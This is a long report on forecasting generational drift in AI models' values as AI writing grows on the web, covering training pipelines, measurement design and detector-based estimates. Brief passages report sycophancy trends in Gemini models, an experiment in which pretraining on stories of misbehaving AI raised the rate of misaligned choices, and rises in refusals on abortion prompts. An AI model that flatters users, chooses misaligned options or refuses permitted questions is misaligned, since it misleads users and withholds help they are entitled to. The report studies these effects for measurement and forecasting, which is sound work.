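# Forecasting how AI models' values will shift as the authorship of public text changes

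## How public text becomes a model's values

Developers train a large language model on trillions of words, most of them from the public web, and then adjust it until it answers questions as an assistant. When asked the same question about rent caps or immigration many times, in many wordings, a model tends to favour one side, hedge, or decline to answer. Some of that tendency plausibly comes from the training text, and who writes that text is changing. A forecaster wants to know whether this change will alter what the next models favour, and by how much.

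News organisations publish less than they did, and some block the programs that collect pages for AI training. Platforms where people once argued in public have closed their posts to outside collection. AI systems write a growing share of what is left. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that by August 2026, about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a model had generated or edited.

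### From a newspaper article to an answer

Suppose a small-town newspaper posts an article on its website about a proposal to cap rents, quoting two landlords and a tenants' group. To reach a model, the page usually has to enter a crawl, which is a copy of a very large number of web pages that a program makes by following links. Common Crawl, a major public source of crawls, is a non-profit that gives researchers, companies and individuals a free copy of the web, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

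Common Crawl's crawler first checks the site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner lists what automated visitors may fetch. Common Crawl states that the crawler follows those instructions, so an opt-out there keeps the article out of the crawl, though it could still reach a model another way. The crawler also favours sites close to the well-linked core of the web, so it is less likely to visit a small newspaper than a national one. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of crawling, only 0.7 billion of them at addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Much of any crawl comes from addresses visited before, so its make-up probably changes more slowly than that of new writing.

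Developers process crawled web text before training models on it. Few publish how they do this, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes starting with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, which run to the end of 2024. Rules on length, symbols, repetition, spam and language reduced these to 38.8 billion. The rent article would probably pass these rules because it is ordinary English prose.

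Removing duplicates brought the count down to 9.7 billion. If other sites had reprinted the article with a different header, the pipeline kept the copy with the latest crawl date. That copy might be an aggregator's, in which case the reporter's words would stay but the record would no longer include the newspaper's name.

Classifiers then sorted every document into one of 24 topics and, within each topic, one of 20 quality bands. The team used collections of chat and question-and-answer text as the quality classifier's examples of good writing, and used the bands to decide how often to repeat a document. In one illustrative curve in the report, the bottom 40% of a topic is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. The rent article could therefore enter the training set seven times or never, depending on a score that nobody designed with rents in mind. The team also tuned the topic shares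 for performance on test tasks, which increased the share of science and software pages and reduced the share left for other topics. About 3.15 billion web documents entered the final mix, one for every eighty at the start, and they supplied 76% of its 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the right token more likely next time. A single article of a thousand tokens changes almost nothing, but patterns across all the text on a topic can have a noticeable effect. In text about rents, for example, these patterns include how often landlords appear as villains and which side's arguments usually come with figures.

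Mid-training is a shorter, later part of pretraining that uses selected, higher-quality text. For Olmo 3, it used 100 billion tokens. High-scoring Common Crawl pages made up 22% of them, and more than half were synthetic data, which is text that a developer deliberately generates with a model. Olmo 3 was then trained further on long documents. At this point the developer has a base model, which continues a passage fluently but makes a poor assistant.

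Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In Olmo 3, it starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next comes preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. The newspaper article need not be used directly in any of these stages. An example answer about rent control might be, perhaps one that gives the case for and against without taking a side. When a tenant asks the released model whether the town should cap rents, both the articles and the example may influence the reply.

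Public text takes time to reach a released model. Olmo 3's web text stops in December 2024, and the models came out in late 2025. This delay helps forecasters because much of the text that will train the next generation is already in public crawls.

### Dispositions and value drift

A model's values are a set of dispositions, which are measurable tendencies in its answers or choices, such as favouring one side of a policy question. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures them by asking a model 50 questions on each of 11 topics and collecting five answers to each question. A second model then estimates how likely each answer is to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates gives three probabilities per topic, and the later probability minus the earlier one is how far the model has moved. For example, fine-tuning a small Llama 3 model on real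 chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38.

Bhatia and colleagues use "value drift" for changes during the post-training of a single model. In this report, it means a change in a disposition from one model generation to the next, whatever the cause. A generation is a newly trained release, not a minor update. In both uses, drift is calculated by subtracting the earlier measurement from the later one.

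Forecasting a shift in a model's values doesn't require deciding whether the model "has" values. If 70 of 100 answers from a model support a rent cap, and only 55 of 100 from its successor do, the disposition has moved by 15 percentage points. People who ask about rents will get different replies whether the answers reflect conviction or only word statistics.

A model's measured disposition depends as much on the test as on the model itself. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a benchmark of political stances, collects earlier findings that measured positions shift with the wording of the prompt, the answer format, the order of the labels and the identity of the user. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, treats the political conduct of deployed systems as a set of policies about whom to answer, what to tell them and whether to engage at all. On that approach,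 a rise in refusals counts as drift even if the remaining answers have the same political lean as before.

### The forecasting chain

The whole forecast rests on one line of arithmetic:

**change in disposition = change in what the training text expresses × sensitivity × survival**

The forecaster then compares the result with the noise floor.

The first factor is how much the views in the training text change when its authorship changes. If local newspapers vanish from the training set and the remaining pages treat rent caps just as the newspapers did, this factor is zero. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to measure views on a policy. It counts the documents that support the policy and those that oppose it, then divides the difference by the sum, which gives a score between −1 and 1.

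Sensitivity is how far a disposition moves for a given change in the training text. Survival is the fraction of a pretraining effect that remains after post-training. The noise floor is the change between model generations that comes from measurement error and from training choices unrelated to who writes the web.

Suppose the share of documents on rent caps that favour them falls from 70% to 60%, which lowers the text's score from 0.4 to 0.2. If sensitivity is 0.5, the base model's score falls by 0.1, and if survival is 0.4, the released model's score falls by 0.04. If such scores commonly move by 0.06 between generations for unrelated reasons, the forecaster should not expect to detect this effect or treat a fall in the score as confirming the forecast.

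*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that mean scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48 over three generations of Google's Gemini. The confidence intervals are narrow, so sampling error does not explain the jump. Public text is unlikely to have changed and then changed back between releases, so the developer's choices are the more likely cause. Outsiders can seldom identify such causes precisely. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 at the same size and finds differences in how they respond to politically framed prompts, but the two generations differ at several stages of training, so the comparison cannot identify which stage was responsible.

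Multiplying the factors is a simplification, and a rough one in places, because sensitivity may not be constant. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned models on mixes of two groups' opinions and tested them on questions outside the training set. The models' answers followed the mix when one group's share was between 30% and 70%, but changed little outside that range. If pretraining works similarly, a ten-point change in a group's share of public text affects a model's values more when the text is fairly evenly split than when one group dominates it.

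Post-training can reverse the effect of pretraining text, so a fraction between zero and one can't always describe how much of that effect survives. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added documents about misbehaving AI to a model's pretraining text. In test scenarios, the resulting base model chose the misaligned option 51% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the added documents. After both models went through the same post-training, the one trained on the added documents chose the misaligned option less often than the other.

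The formula also tracks a shift in the average, so it would miss a loss of variety. That loss is the concern behind model collapse, in which rare content disappears when models train repeatedly on model output. A developer's new post-training data can also change a disposition directly, regardless of what the web contains. The chain has no term for this effect, so it ends up in the noise floor.

### Two starting views

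How much weight the chain deserves depends mostly on survival, and here people start from opposite ends.

One view holds that pretraining text sets lasting tendencies, which post-training hides or reduces. Ceron and colleagues found that the policies a model favours closely match the ones its training documents favour, with an average correlation of 0.88 over eight policy issues, and that this match already appears in most base models. The finding supports the view less than it appears to, because the pretraining sets were very similar in political stance (an average correlation of 0.96), so the study could provide little evidence of what happens when the text changes.

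Better evidence comes from reward models, which developers build from pretrained language models to score answers during some kinds of post-training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten reward models and found that those built on Meta's Llama favoured words of achievement and freedom, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words of love and friendship. The difference remained even when the preference data and tuning process were identical, and they traced it to the pretrained models. The finding shows that a base model's tendencies last through later training, but Llama and Gemma differ in more than their training text, so these tendencies may not come from what particular authors wrote.

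The mathematics of reward tuning suggests why values learned from public text would last. In the idealised form that Christian and colleagues set out, an answer's probability after tuning is proportional to its probability before tuning multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the tuning. If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential terms cancel and the odds between them are unchanged. Reward tuning of this kind therefore changes the odds between two answers only when their rewards differ, and few developers can have a considered reward for every question about rents.

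The opposite view is that developers' post-training decides nearly everything a user sees. By varying only the example answers, Liu and colleagues turned one base model into versions that sided with Democrats over Republicans anywhere from 0% to 99% of the time. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix brought every version back to an even split. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's stances, often very early, and that later preference tuning on standard data rarely changes them. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which covers 29 model lineages, reports that the pattern of questions on which a released model gives way to the user is almost absent from its base model. Timoneda found that political behaviour changed between two releases of xAI's Grok.

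Liu and colleagues' result is the most striking of these, but they trained on 25 rewordings of each test question. The shift was smaller on questions that the training had not covered. Developers can therefore get near-total control on topics they choose to cover, but this doesn't show whether any of them have covered rent caps.

The two camps' experiments mostly don't test each other's claims. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately leave pretraining aside, while Tice and colleagues, who did vary the pretraining text, used small models and a simple post-training recipe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, takes an intermediate position. Under its *persona selection model*, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters drawn from its text, and post-training refines one of them into the assistant. If that is right, a change in who writes public text changes the characters developers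 can choose from. Anthropic is less sure that this account will hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive. Forecasters have reason to share that doubt, because the effects of pretraining may survive post-training less well in future large commercial models than in today's small research models.

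## Choosing a disposition and measuring it across model generations

The forecast must end in a number that someone can measure on the next model. "The next release will lean further left" is too vague, because two careful people could test the release in different ways and reach opposite conclusions. So the forecaster chooses the test first, runs it on the current model, and later runs exactly the same test on the successor.

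### Writing down the target

For rent caps, the target could be the percentage of a model's answers that favour a cap, and the forecast would be the change in that percentage, in percentage points. Each model would answer 40 fixed questions, each in six wordings, five times per wording, which makes 1,200 answers. The answers would come from a dated version of the model with web search switched off.

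The questions are the hardest part to get right, since a question that looks like a test of some value may not be one. To build the test in *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took 104 real queries from chatbot logs, an advice column and a Reddit forum, and had GPT-4o write five replies to each. About 46 people per reply rated how close it came to their own thoughts and filled in a standard questionnaire about their values. A reply became a test item for a value such as tradition only if people who scored higher on that value also tended to rate the reply higher, with a correlation of at least 0.3. Han and colleagues tried a similar check on samples from two older datasets, whose labels recorded what annotators thought a text expressed. Only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their labels. A rent-cap forecaster could run a simpler check by giving the 40 questions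 to some people who support caps and some who oppose them, then dropping the questions that both groups answer alike.

Han and colleagues gave a model six versions of every item, three with the options in reverse order, and averaged the ratings to even out the effects of wording and option order. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) compares five successive GPT versions on ten survey questions and averages over ten wordings.

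Repeating each question reduces the effect of chance. If two models each favour a cap about half the time, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.5/n), where n is the number of independent answers from each. With 100 answers each, that is 7 percentage points, so a fall from 70 supporting answers to 55 is only about twice its standard error. With 1,200 each, it is 2 points. The true error is larger because five answers to the same wording tend to be similar. Extra repeats also don't remove the bias from a badly chosen question.

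A single left–right score can also combine behaviors that change independently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, scored on five axes. Separate axes distinguish, for example, a model that voices its own opinion from one that covers the two sides unequally. For rent caps, recording support, opposition, neutrality and refusal as four separate percentages is enough.

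### Pinning down the model

*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) recommends locking the model version by using an identifier that includes a date. Developers often update commercial models and don't always tell users, so the product name alone can refer to different systems in March and in June.

Chat apps seldom let users lock a version, which can seriously distort comparisons between model generations. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days, through the ordinary consumer interface. On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, the older Opus 5 became much more neutral. The share of its scores that were exactly zero rose from 0.3% to 8% at one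 effort setting and from 2.5% to 14% at another, then fell back. The knowledge cutoff it gave when asked stayed the same throughout. Anyone who had taken a baseline on one of those days would later have recorded a false drift between generations.

Mistral's chatbot changed permanently the same month, when the company moved accounts to a new interface. Its average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, but the most visible sign of the change for users was a renamed menu option.

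Temporary changes appear in weekly monitoring too. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) report that GPT-5 refused abortion prompts more often while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication. The refusal rate returned to its baseline a week later. They do not claim to know the cause. Forecasters can account for such changes by spreading each measurement over several weeks.

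The order of questions also matters. Vasilyev shuffled the list each day but kept the same order for both of that day's runs. Two answers about the same action typically differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more when they came from consecutive days, and so from different orders, than when they came from the same day. For every system except Mistral's, another 24 days added only 0.06 to 0.14 points. Asking each question in a fresh conversation avoids the problem. Search should stay off because a chatbot that reads today's news can change its answer without being retrained.

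A model with a new name may not have new training text either. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses tests of factual knowledge to compare models from the outside, and GPT-5, GPT-5-pro and GPT-5-think score almost identically. This suggests that they are one base model run in different ways. If so, no change in public text could explain a difference in their values, and a forecaster should count them as one generation.

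### What comparisons of successive versions have found

*"Turning right?"*, by Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu, was an early, widely reported comparison. They collected 3,000 answers per model to the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis (Hedrih, 2025, *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*). Newer versions of ChatGPT came out further right, though still on the libertarian left. The study is now mostly of historical interest. The GPT-3.5 versions it compared have the date codes 0613 and 1106 (ZME Science, *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*), so they are less than five months apart and belong to one generation.

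*Changing Tunes* (Nogueira et al., 2026) followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, asking them 200 questions a week on 12 political topics, drawn from real changes in regulation. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved slightly to the right, more on some topics and in some models than in others. The shifts often coincided with new releases. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen et al., 2025) queried twelve models almost daily and found both gradual drift and sudden steps. Some of the steps matched known updates, but others had no obvious explanation.

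Nogueira and colleagues also found that the models hedged more over time, which can look like a shift in political lean. Suppose a model gives left-leaning answers 50% of the time, right-leaning answers 10%, and neutral ones otherwise. Its successor hedges more, and those figures drop to 35% and 7%. The net left lean falls from 40 points to 28, so a left–right score would show a 12-point move to the right, even though left-leaning answers still outnumber right-leaning ones five to one. Reporting separate percentages for neutral answers and refusals would reveal the increase in hedging.

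Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and concluded that, apart from Grok, they had not changed significantly in response to the shift in Washington politics. This need not contradict *Changing Tunes*, because a short quiz could easily miss a small shift. Users' impressions are also unreliable. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of people complained that the newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 responses from GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini and found no significant difference in empathy (p = 0.115). Two of those three are small models, though, so the study did not quite test the change users complained about.

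Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing and compared their ratings with those of a national sample of Americans. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. They rated breaches of loyalty and authority as less serious than people did, and breaches of care, fairness and liberty as more serious. The newer models in this sample are mostly also larger, so the trend can't be attributed to generation alone.

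Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, looked at the spread of answers as well as their direction. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers on ten value dimensions, such as tradition and achievement. In their plots of GPT-2, GPT-4o and GPT-5, each later model's answers form a tighter cluster, and the Qwen and Llama lines show a similar pattern. Including GPT-2 weakens the GPT result, because that model dates from 2019 and was never trained as an assistant, and Zhang and colleagues find that such training narrows the spread. Among the chat models, their dispersion figures rise from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. Xylogiannopoulos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evidence of progressive ChatGPT models self-convergence*, report convergence across ChatGPT models, but they measured text similarity,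 which reflects wording rather than stance.

Two studies of OpenAI's models found political shifts in opposite directions. Aksoy and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 4,000 answers and found the newer models less left-leaning. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, gave the Political Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and found GPT-5.2 the furthest left on economics. They averaged over six personas they had told the models to adopt, five of them from Argentine politics, which may explain part of the disagreement.

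### When the test produces the finding

Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran the questionnaire in English and in Spanish, and the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o went in opposite directions. On the economic axis, where lower means further left, the score rose from −2.77 to −1.86 in English, a move to the right. In Spanish it fell from −1.72 to −2.15, a move to the left. Switching GPT-3.5 from English to Spanish shifted its score by 1.05, or 88% of the average gap between the three models in English. Part of this shift may come from the translation of the questionnaire rather than from the models, but a forecast still has to specify the language used.

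A dispute in 2026 showed how much the instructions around a question can matter. The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and recorded whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, compared with 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

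The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level. A critic repeated the audit on two of the models and then removed the conditions step by step. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments fell each time:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Repeat with the Post's instructions | about the same | 38% |
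| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions, no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, had a supposed right-wing answer with little support on the right. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

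Some of the lean remained. The critic had two newer AI models rescore the answers in the last row for any preference between the sides. They found that 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's leaned at least somewhat left. So 16% or 73% of the same GPT-5.5 answers count as biased, depending on the scoring rule.

The critic makes the stronger case about ordinary use, because few people ask for a view on the death penalty in 30 words, though the Post's figures may still be accurate for very short answers. Removing the word limit alone moved GPT-5.5's score by 18 points, so an auditor who relaxed the limit between two generations would report a large move towards balance even if the model had not changed. If the auditor kept the limit, a successor that had learned to fit both sides into 30 words would score as more balanced even if its longer answers were no different. Asking for answers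 at two lengths guards against both errors.

Answers also depend on the task in which a question comes up. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. They posed the same choices on their own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. One experiment used the choices to estimate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. Changing the task shifted these rates by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the prompt and changing the randomness setting had much smaller effects, and the broad ranking of different kinds of outcome mostly stayed the same.

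When Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare countries, all five favoured rich northern countries more on the bare question than on average across tasks, so the bare question isn't a neutral midpoint either. The most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of 60 comparisons, versus 15 for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. If that pattern holds within a line of models, a successor could match its predecessor on bare questions about rents and still write quite different news articles about them. A forecaster interested in news articles should therefore test the models by having them write some.

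### A noise floor for adjacent generations

The best basis for estimating the noise floor is *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares three generations from each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Every model answered the same 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, in three prompt formats, for a total of about 36,000 answers. Subtracting each generation's score on each test from the next generation's score gives 40 changes.

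The average change, ignoring direction, was 8.0 points. To estimate how much change chance alone would produce, Fan and colleagues pooled the generations in each line, as if the model had never changed, and drew simulated scores from the pooled rates. The simulated changes averaged 2.2 points, and that average exceeded 3.3 in only one simulation in a thousand. The simulation treats answers as independent, which they are not, so 2.2 is only a rough estimate. The 8.0-point average is fairly robust, staying between 6.4 and 9.4 when any one test or line is left out.

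The 40 changes vary widely around the average. Their median is 5.7 points, but four exceed 20. Mistral's scores moved by 3.7 points on average and Qwen's by 11.3. The average change was 4.5 points on a test of social stereotypes and 14.6 on another test of social bias.

The second and third Yi models are almost a control for changes in public text, since they differ in size but came out at the same time. Their scores still differ by 8.9 points on average, so differences this large can evidently arise with almost no change in public text.

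Fan and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion parameters for truthfulness, fairness and safety, not policy views. Political scores may be somewhat steadier. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that scores moved by 2% to 9% of the axis's length at each step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, depending on the axis and the language. For a topic score on a 0–100 scale, 8 points is a reasonable default floor between adjacent generations, and 5 would be optimistic. The 8 points include any effect of changes in the training text, so the true floor could be a little lower.

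This standard is hard to meet. In the rent-cap example, the released model's score fell by 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, which equals 2 points in the percentage of supporting answers, or a quarter of the default floor. The root-mean-square of Fan and colleagues' 40 changes, which gives more weight to large changes, is about 11 points. A shift measured in a single comparison would therefore have to be about 22 points to be two standard errors from zero. Detecting a 2-point shift would take about 120 independent comparisons, and no developer has released nearly that many model generations.

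A forecaster can detect smaller changes by measuring other topics with the same test. Han and colleagues subtract a model's average rating across all items from its score on each value, which removes any change that comes from a new model agreeing more readily with everything. Changes on topics whose coverage has stayed the same also show how much that line of models tends to move, which is better evidence than an average over Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

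### Why the cause stays open

As in the comparison of Gemma 2 with Gemma 3, too much changed at once for any of these studies to single out training text as the cause. Five of the eight steps between generations in Fan and colleagues' sample keep the model's size constant, and the average change across those five is still 7.7 points. But those steps combine new pretraining data with changes to the architecture, to how the model splits text into tokens, or to the instruction tuning. Fan and colleagues say their audit does not isolate a mechanism, and Kirgis says the same of the moral ratings. Models from one developer cluster together, which fits an explanation based on post-training, but Kirgis does not claim to have shown that post-training is the cause.

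The difficulty is greater for closed models because outsiders cannot inspect the training data. *"Turning right?"* states that the shifts it reports "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets", but OpenAI does not publish those datasets, so the statement is weak evidence.

The timing of a shift doesn't settle its cause either. The shifts in *Changing Tunes* often arrived with new releases, which can bring new text and new post-training together. Bhatia and colleagues showed that post-training can move a stance by itself. Some positions look like deliberate choices. In the Post's audit, when xAI's Grok 4.3 gave arguments for only one side, they were more often left-leaning than right-leaning, but on trans rights it took only a right-leaning position, which matches Elon Musk's. The Decoder reads this as a sign that someone intervened on that topic.

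Testing base models would narrow down the possible causes of a shift. Developers of open lines such as Qwen and Gemma usually publish the base model next to the assistant, and asking both the same questions would show whether a shift was present before post-training. Fan and colleagues tested only the chat versions. Even a shift in the base model could come from how the developer chose and filtered pages, with no change in who wrote them.

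## Measuring who writes public text

To predict how a change in authorship will affect a model, a forecaster has to know how large the change is. Nobody keeps a register of who writes the web, so researchers estimate the AI-written share by running samples of pages through detectors. They track newspapers by counting titles and jobs. Published estimates of the AI-written share vary from 10% to 50%, mostly because the studies count different pages.

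### AI-written text on the web

The most thorough estimate comes from Visokay and colleagues, who sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They sorted websites into six tiers by centrality, which is higher for sites with many links from other well-linked sites, and sampled enough pages from each tier to compare them. Each page had at least 500 characters of text, not counting menus and other boilerplate. They then ran one or two detectors on each page, which are programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote or edited a text.

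After correcting for the detectors' errors, an estimated 23.6% of pages contained AI-written text in August 2026. The estimated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

The share is 11.6% in the most central tier, which includes WordPress.org, Yahoo, Harvard and the Financial Times, and 27.5% in the least central tier. The two lowest tiers, where the sample includes a Louisville dog-walking service and a French roofing contractor, hold 70.5% of pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. A small-town newspaper's site probably ranks low, among the pages changing fastest.

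AI-written text is most common on English pages. It appears on 32.8% of pages entirely in English, 20.2% of pages that mix English with another language, and 17.0% of pages with no English. The last figure is the least certain, and varied between about 13% and 18% when Visokay and colleagues changed their modelling assumptions.

A second survey, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), reports much lower numbers. The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, ran one of the same detectors on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl releases. In July 2026 the detector flagged 10% of pages. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it flagged over a third.

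The two surveys do agree on which kinds of site have the most AI-written text:

| Domain type | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026, all languages | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026, English only |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

### Correcting for detector error

A detector flags some human-written pages by mistake and misses some AI-written ones. The share it flags is therefore a mixture:

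flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

**true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)**

Suppose a detector flags 22% of pages, and that it flags 2% of human-written pages and 85% of AI-written ones. The true share of AI-written pages is then (0.22 − 0.02) / (0.85 − 0.02), or 24.1%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, 241 would be AI-written. The detector would flag 205 of those and wrongly flag 15 of the 759 human-written pages, for a total of 220.

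When AI-written text is rare, errors in the detector's assumed false-positive rate matter more than errors in its assumed detection rate. If the detector flags 3% of pages, raising the assumed false-positive rate from 1% to 2% halves the estimate, from 2.4% to 1.2%. The detection rate matters more when AI-written text is common. If the detector flags 22% of pages, lowering the assumed detection rate from 85% to 70% raises the estimate from 24.1% to 29.4%.

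Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on crawls from before 2022, when models wrote very little of the web. They set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag 1% of human-written English test texts. It flagged 4.5% of crawled pages entirely in English and 28.5% of pages mixing English with another language. Assuming a 1% false positive rate for the mixed pages would therefore lead to a large overestimate of AI writing in 2019.

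The detection rate is harder to measure because no one has a large set of real web pages known to be AI-written. Visokay and colleagues instead used collections of texts that other researchers had generated with models. Open Pangram detected 66% to 100% of the English texts, depending on the collection. They excluded one collection because the detector's developers had used part of it for training. Including it would have raised the apparent detection rate for fully AI-generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated share of AI-written pages by about a fifth.

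The detection rate for text in other languages was only 36%. At that rate, and with few false positives, each extra percentage point of flagged pages adds nearly three points to the corrected share, so small detector errors cause large errors in the estimate.

The published estimate comes from a statistical model that jointly estimates the detectors' error rates and the true share for each type of page. Its 95% interval runs from 22.9% to 24.4%, which understates the full uncertainty. The model assumes that the error rates shifted only once, after 2021. In a small pilot, Visokay and colleagues let the rates drift from crawl to crawl. The final share was then between 9% and 22%, with a decline late in the series, and the data could not distinguish the two versions.

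Some drift is plausible, since people who read a lot of chatbot prose may begin to write like it and set off more false alarms. But evidence also suggests the rise is real. According to the Pew Research Center's account of its method, a commercial detector that flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT showed the same upward trend across seven crawls. The company that makes this detector also makes Open Pangram, so the check is not fully independent. A forecaster could reasonably take 24% as the central estimate, with a range of perhaps 15% to 28%.

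Detectors also differ in what they count as AI-written. Open Pangram flagged 94% of texts that people had written with a model, while the second detector, Binoculars, flagged 34%. A blog post that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied up may therefore count as AI-written in one study and human-written in another.

### Why the two surveys disagree

Both surveys ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, a month apart. Pew looked only at English pages, where Visokay and colleagues found more AI-written text than on other pages, so language can't explain the gap. The fair comparison is between Pew's 10% and Visokay and colleagues' 28% to 33%, depending on whether pages only partly in English count.

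Pew reports the share of pages its detector flagged without correcting for the detector's errors, but this explains only a little of the gap between its estimate and higher ones. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught only 66% of AI-written pages, the lowest rate for English in Visokay and colleagues' tests, the correction would raise Pew's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

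The choice of pages probably matters more. Pew sampled at random from the English pages in each crawl, whereas Visokay and colleagues included only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Across all the crawls they used, 58% of captured pages met that requirement. If the detector flagged none of the other 42%, a flagged share of 32.8% among qualifying pages would become 19% among all pages.

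The two teams also gave the detector different text. Pew used everything in the body of the page, which normally includes menus and footers, so an AI-written article could be mixed with a lot of human-written boilerplate. Pew also chose its own cut-off score. Its set-up wrongly flagged about 1% of old pages as AI-written, while Visokay and colleagues' set-up wrongly flagged 4.5% of old English pages. A set-up that flags fewer human-written pages probably catches fewer AI-written ones too, so Pew's true detection rate may be below 66%.

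Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they dropped the length requirement and stopped removing boilerplate. They say this range brackets Pew's 10%, but all of it is above 10%, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

The higher figure is the better starting point for forecasting a model's values. Developers also discard very short pages and boilerplate before training, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3, so the pages Visokay and colleagues counted are closer to the ones a model learns from.

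### New pages and old pages

A crawl contains pages from many years, and the newer ones are more likely to be AI-written. This is why the Pew Research Center found that 10% of all pages were AI-written, but 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release. However, only 10% to 15% of the pages in its samples had a date, and dated pages are probably more often blog posts and articles than shop listings or contact pages. Pew notes that Dolezal and colleagues (2026) also found 35%, for newly published websites in the Internet Archive.

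The share is even higher among new articles, but it has stopped rising. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing firm Graphite, examined 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with three detectors and averaged the results. It counts an article as AI-written if AI wrote most of its text. The share reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release, 49.6% in early 2025, and 49.9% a year later.

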